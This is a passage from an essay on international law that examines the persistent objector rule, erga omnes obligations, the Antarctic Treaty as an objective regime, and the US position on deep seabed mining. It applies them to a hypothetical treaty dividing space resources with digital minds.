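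The International Court of Justice (1951) ruled for Norway. It found no general rule, because some states used a ten-mile limit and others used different ones. It added that a ten-mile rule would in any event be "inapplicable as against Norway", because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to its coast.

Norway had documented its claim since 1812, when the king decreed that its waters be measured from the outermost island. In 1869 the government relied on that decree to justify a straight line 26 miles long, and in 1889 it drew four more, the longest 23.6 miles. It explained the system to the League of Nations in 1929.

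The persistent objector rule rests largely on the Court's remark about Norway's opposition, but the Court didn't need that remark to decide the case. Once it found that there was no ten-mile rule, Norway had nothing to be exempt from. Elias also notes, in *Some Remarks on the Persistent Objector Rule in Customary International Law*, that the British lawyer Ian Brownlie read the judgment as treating Norway as a late objector that had departed from the law while other states tolerated it. If Brownlie was right, Norway won partly because Britain had waited too long to complain.

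### A fugitive in Lima

Supporters of the rule cite one other case, the International Court of Justice's *Asylum Case* (1950). After a failed rebellion in Peru, the opposition leader Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima. Colombia gave him asylum and claimed the right to decide by itself that his offence was political, which would have obliged Peru to let him leave the country. It relied on several treaties and a custom it said existed among Latin American states.

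The Court found those states' practice too inconsistent to amount to a custom. It also held that even if some of them shared one, Peru had repudiated it by not ratifying the conventions that contained the rule.

Peru therefore stayed outside the alleged custom by not ratifying, without having to protest. The objector in the example settlement can't count on the same treatment, because Colombia was claiming a regional custom. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) apply a stricter test to regional customs than to general ones. Each state concerned must have accepted the practice as law, and in the *Asylum* case Colombia had to prove this. A general custom can bind states that never expressed a view. If the 150 members claimed that clause 2 had become general custom, the objector's refusal to sign the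 settlement might show only that it disliked the treaty.

### What an objector has to do

The International Law Commission (2018) sets out in Conclusion 15 when a state can exempt itself from a customary rule by objecting to it. The state must object while the rule is still forming, express the objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it persistently. If it does, the rule is "not opposable" to it, meaning that other states cannot invoke the rule against it. The exemption lasts only as long as the objection does, and the state has to prove that it qualifies.

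According to the Commission's commentary on these conditions, a government can object in writing or in speech, but it must address the objection to other governments, so a speech to its own parliament is not enough. It must repeat the objection whenever silence would reasonably suggest that it had dropped it, though it need not respond every time the subject arises. It must also keep objecting after the rule has become law for everyone else.

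Green, in *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission*, draws on a six-year study of the rule to compare these conditions with what states have done. He thinks the Commission should have listed consistency as a separate condition, because a government that protested nine times and endorsed the rule the tenth time would be persistent but inconsistent. A single contrary statement can apparently defeat a state's objection, and Green gives Turkey's position on anti-personnel landmines as an example. But he also cites American objections to a ban on herbicides in war as evidence that states don't always demand perfect consistency.

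When a state objects to a forming custom, its statements count for more than its actions. According to Green, Britain objected to the ban on reprisals against civilians by statement alone, and a state need not practise what it claims the right to do. Breaking a rule without saying anything doesn't establish an objection, although it can reinforce a stated one. The objector could therefore respect the 90/10 division for decades and remain exempt from it, as long as it kept saying it had no duty to do so. If it mined the digital minds' share but said nothing, it would probably lose its exemption.

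Green also observes that if the rule existed only to protect consent, one clear refusal would be enough. He defends the requirement of persistence on practical grounds, because it tests whether a government means its objection and makes the legal position clear to other states.

### How often the rule has mattered

Many scholars doubt that the rule has much effect. In 1985 two American law professors, Ted Stein and Jonathan Charney, separately examined the evidence and found little practice to support it. Dumberry (2010), in *Incoherent and Ineffective*, reconsidered whether early and constant objection should exempt a state, and Green counts him among the writers who doubt that the rule exists. Anthony D'Amato claimed in 2014 that no state had ever invoked it. But Maurice Mendelson had already written in 1998 that anyone who looked hard enough would find plenty of practice.

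Green examined how often states invoke the rule and took a middle position. He calls D'Amato's claim demonstrably wrong and finds that states are invoking the rule more often this century, but still not very often. He also criticised the Commission for writing in 2016 that states invoke it "quite frequently". The Commission changed this to "not infrequently" in the final text of 2018. Some members of the Commission doubted that the rule existed at all, but no government that commented on the draft objected to including it. Switzerland accepted the rule but said it had never used it.

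It is harder to find a state that kept its exemption after everyone else had accepted a rule. Several maritime powers resisted the extension of territorial waters to twelve miles, but accepted it as part of a wider bargain on the law of the sea. Japan opposed the exclusive fishing zones claimed by its Pacific neighbours, but eventually accepted them too. Charney concluded that the real use of objecting is to force a compromise while a rule is still taking shape.

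Elias accepts much of this history but not the sceptics' conclusion. He argues that nobody could show that the new zones bound Japan before it gave in, and that Japan obtained agreements that were deliberately vague about whether the zones were lawful. The United States objected to coastal states' control over migratory tuna and imposed retaliatory trade embargoes on those that enforced it. In 1987 it signed a treaty that gave American boats access to ten million square miles of the South Pacific. Elias counts this as a successful objection, although an embargo from a smaller country would have achieved much less.

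Charney also objected to the persistent objector rule on theoretical grounds. If custom binds states because they consent to it, a state that doesn't consent is free whether or not it protests persistently. If custom binds them for some other reason, protest should make no difference. Either way, persistent objection wouldn't determine whether a state is bound. Elias replies that consent need not be all or nothing, since a legal system can let majorities make law in general while exempting a determined minority, as long as the exemption is hard to earn. That answers the charge of incoherence, but it leaves open how much a minority should be able to refuse. South Africa, which Elias calls the sceptics' trump card, tested the limits of that exemption.

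### South Africa's objection

After the First World War, the League of Nations gave South Africa a mandate to govern South West Africa, a former German colony that is now Namibia. South Africa extended apartheid to the territory. In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued South Africa at the International Court of Justice for breaking the terms of the mandate.

In 1966 the Court rejected their claims without deciding whether apartheid was lawful. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the case. The prevailing judges held that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal interest of their own in how South Africa treated the territory's inhabitants. They also held that international law did not allow a member of a community to sue in the public interest. Only states can bring cases before the Court, so the inhabitants could not sue either,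 and nobody could obtain a ruling on their treatment.

Four years later the Court took a different view of such duties in a case about Barcelona Traction, a bankrupt power company that was incorporated in Canada, operated in Spain and belonged mostly to Belgian shareholders. Belgium sued Spain over the company's treatment and lost, because the right to complain was Canada's. In its judgment, the Court distinguished duties that a state owes to another state from duties that it owes to the international community as a whole. All states have a legal interest in the second kind, which the Court called obligations *erga omnes*, "towards all". Its examples were the bans on aggression and genocide and basic human rights, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination.

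Many lawyers read this passage as a correction of the 1966 judgment, though it did not change the result for Belgium. Later in its judgment on Belgium's case, the Court said that the worldwide human rights treaties did not give states a general power to protect victims of other nationalities, so lawyers could disagree about how far the new principle went.

Meanwhile, the General Assembly had ended South Africa's mandate over South West Africa in October 1966, and in 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence there illegal. The Council then asked the Court what consequences this had for other states. In its 1971 advisory opinion, the Court said that South Africa had to leave. It called a system of distinctions based exclusively on race a flagrant violation of the purposes and principles of the UN Charter.

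As Elias recounts, South Africa's lawyers argued that their country had never violated racial equality and was only promoting separate development for different communities. They did not claim a right to discriminate. If so, South Africa was not a persistent objector, because it claimed to accept the rule and disputed only what the rule required. Elias answers that accepting a rule cannot be separated from interpreting it, so he treats South Africa as a disguised objector whose protests had no legal effect.

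The case is weaker evidence against the persistent objector rule than the sceptics need. The Court relied on the UN Charter, which South Africa had signed as a founding member, and states now also treat the ban on apartheid as peremptory. Either reason could explain why South Africa lost, even if ordinary custom does not bind a state that has always opposed it. The legal defeat also did not change the situation quickly, since Namibia became independent only in 1990.

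### States outside the United Nations

The 1971 opinion also dealt with states that had not joined the UN, which at the time included Switzerland and both German states. The Court said the Charter's provisions on Security Council decisions did not bind them. But it found that the end of the mandate and the illegality of South Africa's presence applied to every state in the sense that none could make the situation lawful by dealing with South Africa. A non-member that made an agreement with South Africa about Namibia could not expect the UN or its members to recognise it.

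The Court went further in its formal conclusions, saying that it was incumbent on non-members to assist the UN's action. It is unclear how a state could owe assistance under decisions that did not bind it. The narrower reading, that non-members could not make other states recognise their dealings, is easier to defend.

The narrower reading would let the example settlement's 150 members refuse to recognise some of a holdout's transactions. If the holdout sold titles to asteroids that clause 2 reserves for digital minds, members' courts could treat the titles as worthless. The comparison is imperfect because the UN had taken over the League's responsibility for a particular territory, which South Africa had governed only under the mandate, and nobody has given the 150 states a similar responsibility for space.

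The Court also limited non-recognition so that it would not hurt the people it was meant to help. States could ignore many South African acts in Namibia, but they should still recognise registrations of births, deaths and marriages. A similar exception would matter to digital minds. A member might reject a holdout's certificate that a company owned a mind but accept a record showing when the mind was created, or that its owner had freed it.

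### What a duty owed to everyone changes

The *erga omnes* status of an obligation determines who may complain about a breach, but the obligation itself must come from another source, such as a treaty or custom. A state that stays outside a custom by objecting to it owes that duty to nobody, so there is no breach for other states to complain about, even if 150 of them want to. This is easy to miss because the best-known *erga omnes* duties, such as the bans on slavery and genocide, are also peremptory, and their peremptory rank defeats the objection.

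A state may have the right to complain and still have no court that can hear its case. In 1989 Australia signed a treaty with Indonesia to share the oil under the sea off East Timor, which Indonesia had invaded in 1975. Portugal, the former colonial power, sued Australia for disregarding the Timorese people's right to self-determination. The International Court of Justice agreed in 1995 that the duty to respect this right is owed *erga omnes* (to all states). But it refused to decide the case, because it could not judge Australia's treaty without first judging Indonesia's presence in East Timor, and Indonesia had not accepted its jurisdiction.

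The same obstacle could protect the permanent member and its customers. Suppose the permanent member forces digital minds to work and sells their labour to a company in one of the 150 states. Another of those states might sue the buyer's government for allowing the purchase. If the Court had to rule on the permanent member's conduct before it could rule on the purchase, it could not decide the case, however many states were owed the duty.

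In 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice over the Myanmar army's attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The Gambia is thousands of miles away and had suffered no injury, but the Court had jurisdiction because both countries had joined the Genocide Convention, which allows its parties to bring disputes there. Myanmar objected that The Gambia was not specially affected. In 2022 the Court ruled that every party has an interest in every other party's compliance, so any of them can sue. Lawyers call duties owed to all the parties to a treaty, rather than to the whole world, *erga omnes partes*.

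On 19 November 2026, the Court ruled by nine votes to six in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that Myanmar had committed genocide. The Court had never before held a state directly responsible for committing genocide (Trapp, *The Court Has Now Opened the Door*, 2026). According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, Myanmar must investigate suspects, let displaced people return safely, and restore or replace their property, paying compensation where that is not enough. Within two years it must report on what it has restored and how much compensation it proposes. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair (AFP, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair*, 2026).

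A state that can bring a case does not necessarily represent the victims. Bajpai (2026), in *Standing Is Not Representation*, asks who will speak for the Rohingya on compensation. Digital minds would face the same problem if a friendly government sued on their behalf. The government could win a ruling that forced labour must end and still settle for terms the minds would have refused, perhaps because its own companies wanted access to the freed computing capacity.

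If the settlement included a clause like the one in the Genocide Convention, any of the 150 could sue the leaver for breaches committed while it was a member. Suing the objector would be harder, because the 150 would need to show that the rule bound it as custom and get its consent to the Court's jurisdiction.

### Pressure without a court

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, any state can respond to a breach of an *erga omnes* duty without going to court. It can demand that the breach stop, ask for guarantees against repetition and seek reparation on behalf of the victims, but it cannot claim compensation for itself if it suffered no loss.

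The articles are less clear about countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break international law, such as suspending a trade treaty, but become lawful when a state uses them to make another state stop a breach. An injured state may take countermeasures within limits, but may never use force. For states that have suffered no injury, the Commission left the question open, saying only that its text did not affect their right to take "lawful measures". Sanctions on South Africa under the Security Council's authority had a different legal basis.

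The main benefit of being a persistent objector is protection from countermeasures. If clause 4 became custom and the objector had kept its exemption, its refusal to pay would not be a breach, so the 150 could not suspend its treaty rights in response. They could still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as cutting foreign aid.

### How the objector could stay outside clauses 2 and 4

The objector has opposed the settlement since the first draft, which is the safest time to start because it is hard to identify exactly when a practice becomes law. Green warns that even a vigilant state may object too late. Besides announcing that it won't sign, the objector should tell other governments that it rejects any duty to divide space resources 90/10 or to pay into the common fund, whether the duty comes from a treaty or from custom. A general complaint about the settlement might leave doubt about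 which rules it was rejecting.

After that, the objector would have to speak up whenever silence could look like acceptance. Suppose the members hold a review conference every five years, and the General Assembly votes each year on a resolution calling clause 2 binding on all states. The objector should vote against the resolution and explain why. If it attends the conference, it should restate its position there. It doesn't have to answer every speech or newspaper article.

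The bigger danger is that the objecting state will contradict itself, because a government has many departments and their leaders change. A new finance minister who wanted a favour from the fund might say that every country is obliged to contribute. A space agency might sign a joint statement endorsing the digital share. Either statement could end the exemption. The objector could still make voluntary payments, but it should label them as gifts every time.

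If the exemption survived, the objector would not be bound by clause 2, but it would not automatically own whatever it took from space. In the *Fisheries* case the Court said that a state draws its own sea limits, but international law determines whether they are valid against other states. The objector would similarly need another rule to support its title to an asteroid.

The objector might never need the exemption. The Commission distinguishes a lone objector from a significant number of objecting states, in which case no general custom forms and there is nothing to be exempt from. With 43 states outside the settlement, including the permanent member, clauses 2 and 4 could easily fail to become general custom. Persistent objection mainly protects the objector in case the others give up. If 35 of them joined later, a custom could form, and the objector's earlier protests could then exempt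 it.

### Why objecting may not work for clause 1

The objector's past objections would not protect it if clause 1 became peremptory. Even before then, to object properly, it would have to tell other governments, repeatedly and without hedging, that it claimed a right to be cruel to conscious digital minds. Embarrassment and foreign pressure can wear down such a position. Green cites Mauritania, which abandoned its stance on female genital mutilation.

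Governments would be more likely to copy South Africa's lawyers. They would accept the rule but dispute the facts, denying, as the Ohio bill would, that any AI system is conscious. If the ban became custom, it would probably bind such a government, and the dispute would be about whether the government had broken it. The government's argument would be stronger than South Africa's, because experts may go on disagreeing about consciousness in machines, while nobody could reasonably doubt that the people of Namibia were people. But the argument would weaken as the evidence for machine consciousness improved, and the government could not switch to objecting to the ban itself once it had begun to lose.

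The objector could avoid this trap by arguing from the start both that it rejects any customary duty towards digital minds and that its software isn't conscious anyway. That would make it harder for other states to say that it had accepted the ban, but also harder for the objector to keep telling them that it opposed cruelty.

### States that come late or stay silent

On the usual view, a new state is bound by customs that formed before it existed. Elias quotes a rule to this effect from the American Law Institute's draft restatement of foreign relations law. Rozakis's *Treaties and Third States* (1975) describes how the new states of Africa and Asia resisted this approach. They preferred treaties, which they could accept or reject, to customs that Western governments presumed they had accepted.

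Their complaint would apply to the settlement too. Suppose a human colony on Mars became independent a century after clause 2 had become custom. It would face a 90/10 division of the resources around it that governments on another planet had made before any of its citizens were born. Since only states can object while a rule is forming, the colony would have had no chance to do so, and neither would a country that broke away from one of the 150.

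A state that stays silent while a custom forms has less to complain about, since it could have objected. Silence doesn't always count as acceptance, and the Commission looks at the circumstances. Failing to protest matters most when a state knows about a concrete action that immediately harms its interests. A landlocked country with no space programme might reasonably say nothing about asteroids for thirty years, but further silence would be much harder to explain if members began seizing cargo that its companies had bought from asteroid miners. Whatever the reason for a state's silence, an objection would come too late once the custom had formed.

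In *Withdrawing from International Custom* (2010), the American law professors Curtis Bradley and Mitu Gulati challenged the standard view that a state can never leave a custom on its own. They pointed out that many treaties let states leave after giving notice. It is odd that a rule a government signed should be easier to escape than one it merely failed to oppose. They also argued that the standard view is fairly recent. Emer de Vattel, an influential eighteenth-century writer on the law of nations, thought states could withdraw from some customs if they announced it in advance. Bradley and Gulati proposed reviving something like this for some customs, but not for peremptory norms.

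Few writers agree with them, and the Commission flatly rejects the idea of a "subsequent objector". Green defends the rejection because it keeps the law stable and limits exceptions. A right to withdraw would also invite opportunism, since a state could take payments from the common fund while it was poor, then withdraw from clause 4 once it was rich enough to have to contribute. Requiring several years' notice would reduce this problem but not remove it.

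The Martian colony has a better case for objecting late than the state that stayed silent, because it never had a chance to object while the custom was forming. A narrow exception could give new states a few years after independence to object to customs that aren't peremptory. Current law has no such exception, so the colony could only break the rule and hope that enough other states did the same to change the custom. Until they did, every shipment from outside the human tenth would be a breach.

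## How outsiders came to accept the Antarctic Treaty

Custom forms slowly, and persistent objectors can escape it. Some lawyers have argued that a treaty can bind outsiders faster if the right states make it for a particular area in everyone's interest. Such a treaty would create an *objective regime*, a set of rules that holds against all states, including those that never signed. If they were right, the 150 members could present clause 2, the 90/10 division of resources beyond Earth, as a regime for outer space, and the objector might not be exempt despite its protests. The usual modern example of an objective regime is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, in which twelve states made rules for a continent.

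### Twelve states make the rules

The twelve were the countries whose scientists had worked in and around Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme of 1957–58. According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023), seven of them claimed territory there, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The other five recognised nobody's claim, though the United States and the Soviet Union each maintained that it had a basis for making one. When the programme ended, the Soviet Union refused to leave its stations, which made a solution urgent.

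Article IV left the dispute over territory unsettled. A state that joins the treaty neither gives up its own claim nor recognises anyone else's. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, so building more bases gives it no legal advantage. No state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

The treaty applies south of 60° south latitude but preserves every state's rights on the high seas. It bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Soldiers may go there to support research, and the states that run the treaty may inspect any station.

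Any member of the United Nations can join the treaty, but only the "consultative parties" make decisions. The twelve original signatories hold that status permanently. A country that joins later holds it only while it does "substantial scientific research" in Antarctica, for example by building a station or sending an expedition. The existing consultative parties decide whether its research is substantial. They at first turned down the Netherlands, which had organised its expeditions jointly with other countries, and the Dutch then decided to mount one of their own.

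Under Article X, each party promises to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the UN Charter, to see that "no one" acts in Antarctica against the treaty's principles or purposes. The parties must therefore try to prevent such acts by outsiders, even though the article doesn't oblige outsiders to comply.

### Waldock's proposal

Sir Humphrey Waldock, a British lawyer, led the drafting of the law of treaties for the International Law Commission. In 1964 he proposed an article on treaties that set up a regime in the general interest for a particular territory, river or area of sea. The states with authority over the area would have to consent. Any outsider that did not protest within a fixed period would count as having accepted the regime and would be bound by its general obligations.

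Waldock wanted treaties like the Antarctic Treaty to become part of general law without waiting for custom to develop. Every state that claimed part of Antarctica had helped to write the treaty, so he thought it would be unacceptable for an outsider to treat the continent as land that belonged to nobody.

Most of Waldock's colleagues disagreed with him, according to the International Law Commission's *Compte rendu analytique de la 739e séance* (1964), the record of their debate on 5 June. Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga of Uruguay objected that foreign ministries would have to study every treaty other countries made, then lodge an unfriendly protest or risk being bound. Abdul Hakim Tabibi of Afghanistan added that officials in some countries already struggled to keep up with the documents international organisations sent them. Even Shabtai Rosenne of Israel, who supported Waldock, noted that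 the UN could take a year to publish a treaty after registering it.

Jiménez de Aréchaga worried more that groups of states would gain a kind of legislative power over the rest of the world. He expected the great powers to use it most, as they had in nineteenth-century Europe. Mustafa Yasseen of Iraq considered the theory that such regimes hold because powerful states can make others respect them. He said this explained why the regimes held but did not justify them.

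Rosenne replied that most of them lived in countries where a parliamentary majority made laws for the minority, and that people did not usually see this as the majority imposing its will. But a parliamentary minority has seats and votes, while outsiders may have had no part in writing a treaty. The comparison would suit the example settlement better if all 193 states had been invited to negotiate it. Jiménez de Aréchaga himself allowed that states might legislate for everyone in exceptional cases, if they represented the great majority of the international community, as the drafters of the UN Charter had. The settlement's 150 members could also claim to represent that majority, but the Charter had the support of all the great powers of 1945.

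The International Law Commission dropped the proposal. The commentary in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) records that all the members accepted that a treaty can impose obligations on outside states only with their consent, and adds that a special rule on objective regimes was unlikely to win general acceptance. The Commission thought the existing rules that a treaty may offer rights to all states and that a treaty rule may become custom went "as far as is at present possible".

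Article 38 of the Vienna Convention leaves open the second of these. The Commission's examples include the Hague rules on land warfare and Swiss neutrality. At the Vienna conference, governments added that a customary rule "recognized as such" binds outsiders, but they did not make clear whose recognition counts. Rozakis, whom Schweisfurth follows, thought the wording allowed both the strict and the more common view of how custom binds, but he preferred the strict one. On either view, Article 38 would not save the 150 members any time, because clause 2 would still have to become custom.

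### Can outsiders ignore an organisation they never joined?

Supporters of objective regimes can also point to the International Court of Justice's 1949 advisory opinion in *Reparation for Injuries*. In September 1948, members of a Zionist armed group killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in Jerusalem. Israel was not yet a UN member when the General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could claim compensation from a responsible government. The Court said it could, reasoning that fifty states, representing the vast majority of the international community, had the power to create an organisation with "objective international personality", meaning that it existed in law even for states that had not joined.

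Schweisfurth criticises this reasoning because the Court offered little support for it besides the number of members. He also finds it paradoxical that states, which have no duty to recognise one another, should have to recognise an organisation that other states have created. He notes that many socialist countries refused for years to recognise the European Economic Community.

Even if the Court was right, its opinion would do little to support clause 2. It allowed the UN to bring a claim, but it did not make non-members follow the Charter. If a court extended the reasoning to a body that held the digital minds' share of space, that body might be able to sue the objector for wrecking its equipment, but it could not use the opinion to show that the objector had to leave 90% of the asteroids alone.

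### Why outsiders respect such regimes

Lawyers who think the Antarctic rules apply to outsiders disagree about how they do so. The disagreement would matter most if a state that had always rejected the treaty built a naval base in Antarctica.

On one view, the states most concerned with an area have a public-law power to regulate it for everybody, so the base would be illegal whatever its owner had said beforehand. The Argentine lawyer José María Ruda told the International Law Commission in 1964 that the international community was not developed enough for such a power. A later German study by Eckart Klein proposed that other states had conferred the power on the states concerned. Schweisfurth answers that conferring a power means consenting to its use, so Klein's account still depends on consent.

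A second explanation is tacit consent, which a state might give by recognising the regime, using it or failing to object. Pakistan, for example, carried out research in Antarctica before it joined the treaty. If it was using a right that the treaty offered to all states, it also had to accept the conditions attached to that right. But many countries have never sent anyone to Antarctica, and their silence may only mean they had no reason to think about it. Tacit consent also wouldn't bind a state that had protested from the start, so that state could build its base.

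Customary law would bind outsiders provision by provision. Jacobsson (1998), in *The Antarctic Treaty System*, concludes that the treaty as such does not bind all states but that some of its provisions are customary law. The ban on military bases is more likely to be one of them than the procedure for admitting new consultative parties. If it is, the owner of the naval base would be bound by the ban unless it had been a persistent objector to that particular rule.

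*Treaties Establishing Objective Regimes*, a chapter on the law of treaties, argues that these regimes can affect outsiders even without customary law. Outsiders do not become parties, but they lose the absolute freedom they had before. This leaves the builder of the base with less freedom but no clear list of duties.

*Le traité sur l'Antarctique comme traité objectif* combines several of these explanations and argues that the treaty affects outsiders indirectly, because the parties use lawful means to persuade them not to endanger it. This fits Article X well and can explain why states with no interest in being bound still cooperate. It is much less useful against a state that will not be persuaded. The parties could make the naval base expensive to supply, but unless some other rule forbade the base, its owner would have done nothing illegal.

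Past cases do little to settle the matter. The Swiss-based scholar Philippe Cahier, whom Schweisfurth quotes, found that the idea of an objective regime had come up only twice in practice, over the Åland Islands in the Baltic and over Namibia. He thought other rules could explain both cases.

### Malaysia asks who may decide for humanity

Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamad, began to challenge the Antarctic system in 1982. In August 1983, Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda asked the UN to add Antarctica to its agenda in *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda* (Jacobs and Omardin, 1983). The request cited a summit of non-aligned countries that had called for a UN study of the continent.

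The UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 42nd Meeting* (1983) covers the opening of the first debate, on 28 November. Malaysia's delegate, Zainal Abidin, praised the treaty as an enlightened experiment for its time, but said it now protected the position of a privileged few. Most countries could not afford the research needed to earn a vote, so they could join only without one. He called this "accession without representation" and said most states would find it extremely difficult to accept. The consultative parties, which had votes, were meeting behind closed doors to negotiate rules for mining. He asked what moral or legal right any group of countries had to appoint itself manager of Antarctica, and suggested treating the continent as the common heritage of mankind, an idea states had already applied to the deep seabed.

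Lloydston Jacobs, speaking for Antigua and Barbuda, objected to the arrogance of a handful of countries that made decisions for everyone else. One of them was South Africa, which most of the world was then shunning over apartheid. Jacobs said his government wanted a UN study and a broader group of decision-makers, not an end to the treaty.

Australia's delegate, Richard Woolcott, replied for the consultative parties. He said that the treaty was open to all countries and had kept the peace, that nobody could realistically agree on a better one, and that trying to replace it might revive the territorial disputes. Chile's delegate, Zegers, stressed what it had cost to explore the continent. He also claimed that states and international bodies had tacitly accepted the system, but two governments were attacking it at the time.

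Zegers had a point, though, because neither government was defending a right to build bases or test weapons in Antarctica. Malaysia also wanted the continent kept peaceful and accepted much of what the twelve had decided in 1959, but it denied that the consultative parties could keep making decisions for everyone. Waldock's proposal would not have separated the existing rules from the authority to make decisions, since an outsider's silence would have committed it to the regime's general obligations. The proposal would have been especially awkward for Antigua and Barbuda, which became independent in 1981, two decades after the treaty came into force. Waldock had conceded that imposing obligations on new states might be a problem.

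### Why Malaysia joined

The debates produced little agreement. Indonesia's delegate said at a 1989 meeting, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Question of Antarctica*, that seven years of discussion had added to the available information without bringing the two sides correspondingly closer.

The consultative parties did change course on mining, however. They adopted a convention on minerals in 1988, but it never came into force, and in 1991 they agreed instead on the Madrid Protocol, which banned mining. *If you can't beat 'em, join 'em*, a student report from New Zealand (Chiang, Ferrar and colleagues, 2012), describes how Malaysia had by 1991 moved from demanding a fair share of the minerals to demanding environmental protection. Citing the scholar B. A. Hamzah, the report suggests that the protocol gave Malaysia a good way to end its campaign.

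New Zealand offered Malaysian scientists the use of its Scott Base in 1996, and they began their research in 1999. Mahathir visited Antarctica in 2002. *The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica* (Tepper and Haward, 2005) traces the change from his challenge to the treaty in 1982 to his recommendation in 2004 that Malaysia join. Malaysia joined on 31 October 2011, the first member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to do so, according to YPASM's *Antarctic Treaty System*.

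Malaysia legally consented to the treaty by joining it, but politically it seems to have been partly persuaded and partly resigned. It had gained access to a research station, the mining plan had been dropped, South Africa had abandoned apartheid, and the treaty system had become more open. But joining did not give Malaysia a vote, so it accepted the arrangement its delegate had criticised in 1983. It is hard to say how much Malaysia's campaign achieved, because Australia and France had their own environmental reasons for abandoning the minerals convention.

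None of this shows that the treaty bound Malaysia before 2011. Malaysia never tested the question by doing something the treaty prohibited.

### Dividing space is harder than closing a continent

The 150 members could reasonably compare Antarctica with space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or an asteroid, and the claims to Antarctica are disputed, so the rule-makers would not be overriding an undisputed owner in either place. The 150 are also far more representative than the twelve were. Malaysia could not reasonably call them a handful, but it could still ask who had authorised them to speak for digital minds.

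Waldock's argument depended on every state that claimed territory in Antarctica having taken part in the treaty. Nobody has territorial authority in space, so the 150 would have no better claim to regulate it than the other 43. The twelve also included both superpowers. A settlement without the permanent member would be more like an Antarctic Treaty without the Soviet Union, which already had stations in Antarctica and would have been free to fortify them.

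A bigger difference is that the Antarctic rules mostly forbid things. A country with no plans for Antarctica complies by doing nothing, and it loses little if others comply too. Clause 2 would hand out shares, so an objector that did nothing would still see other parties take resources it might have wanted later, and it would have much more reason to protest. The consultative parties provoked some of the sharpest criticism from outsiders when they tried to write rules for exploiting Antarctica's minerals. They then abandoned the attempt, largely for environmental reasons, so the episode doesn't prove that dividing resources is impossible, but they found a ban easier to sustain.

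The members could make clause 2 more like Article IV by freezing the dispute. They might agree that nobody would take anything from the digital minds' 90% for fifty years, and that nothing done in the meantime would affect anyone's claim to it. A state that denied that digital minds could own property might accept this without changing its position. The drawback is that the minds would receive nothing during that time. The members would also have to agree on the freeze early, because it would be much harder to win support for it once companies had started mining asteroids. The Antarctic parties banned mining before anyone could do it profitably.

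Persuasion might work on the objector. Members could offer its scientists places on their missions, as New Zealand offered Scott Base, and perhaps a vote on how to run the regime. They should not make the vote depend on having a space programme, because that would repeat the arrangement Malaysia complained about, with a much more expensive requirement. If the objector accepted the places, it should state in writing that it still rejected the 90/10 division. The permanent member might have its own rockets, in which case the members would have little to offer it.

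## The United States outside the deep seabed regime

The United States, a permanent member of the Security Council, already refuses to join a worldwide agreement on sharing resources. That agreement is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has more than 170 parties and covers mining of the deep seabed. Potato-sized nodules on the deep ocean floor contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Under the convention, these minerals are the common heritage of humanity, nobody may mine them without an international contract, and countries must share the proceeds fairly. Since 2025 the United States has been preparing to license mining on its own. Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, but the old legal argument over such mining may soon apply to minerals that have actually been extracted.

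### How the United States came to be outside

In December 1969 the UN General Assembly asked states not to exploit the seabed beyond national jurisdiction until they had agreed on rules for it. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, and the United States voted against. On 17 December 1970 the Assembly adopted a Declaration of Principles by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions, and this time the United States voted in favour. The Declaration called the area and its resources the "common heritage of mankind" and left the details to an international regime that states had yet to negotiate. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *May the United States Unilaterally Conduct or Regulate Activities in the Area*, quotes the American representative's explanation that the future regime would settle what "common heritage" meant. Because states agreed on the phrase before agreeing on its meaning,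 they can still disagree about what the United States accepted.

As the Congressional Research Service's *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026) explains, Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980, while countries were still negotiating a treaty. The Act allowed the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies until a treaty took effect. It declared deep seabed mining a freedom of the high seas, like navigation, which any country may exercise with reasonable regard for others. It also disclaimed American sovereignty over the seabed or ownership of it. An American licence can therefore keep out other Americans, but it gives its holder no right against a company from a country that doesn't recognise the licence.

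The negotiators adopted the Convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it, and Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union were among the abstainers. Part XI covers the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, known as the Area, and puts mining there under the control of a new body, the International Seabed Authority. Article 137 forbids any state, company or person to acquire rights to the Area's minerals except under Part XI, and bars recognition of rights acquired any other way.

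President Ronald Reagan accepted the Convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation, as existing law, but refused to sign because of Part XI. In its original form, Part XI required companies to share their mining technology, capped production, and would eventually have allowed three-quarters of the members to amend the mining system for everyone, including members that had voted against the amendment.

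In 1984 the United States and seven other industrial countries (Belgium, Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and West Germany) reached a Provisional Understanding to coordinate mining outside the Convention. The Environmental Law Institute, an American research organisation, considers that such arrangements could plausibly offer companies legal certainty in the 1980s, because several governments supported one another's licences. But the commission preparing for the new Authority declared that nobody should recognise a rival regime, and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, called the arrangement "wholly illegal". Tommy Koh, who had presided over the Convention's negotiation, suggested asking the International Court of Justice for an opinion.

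### The 1994 renegotiation

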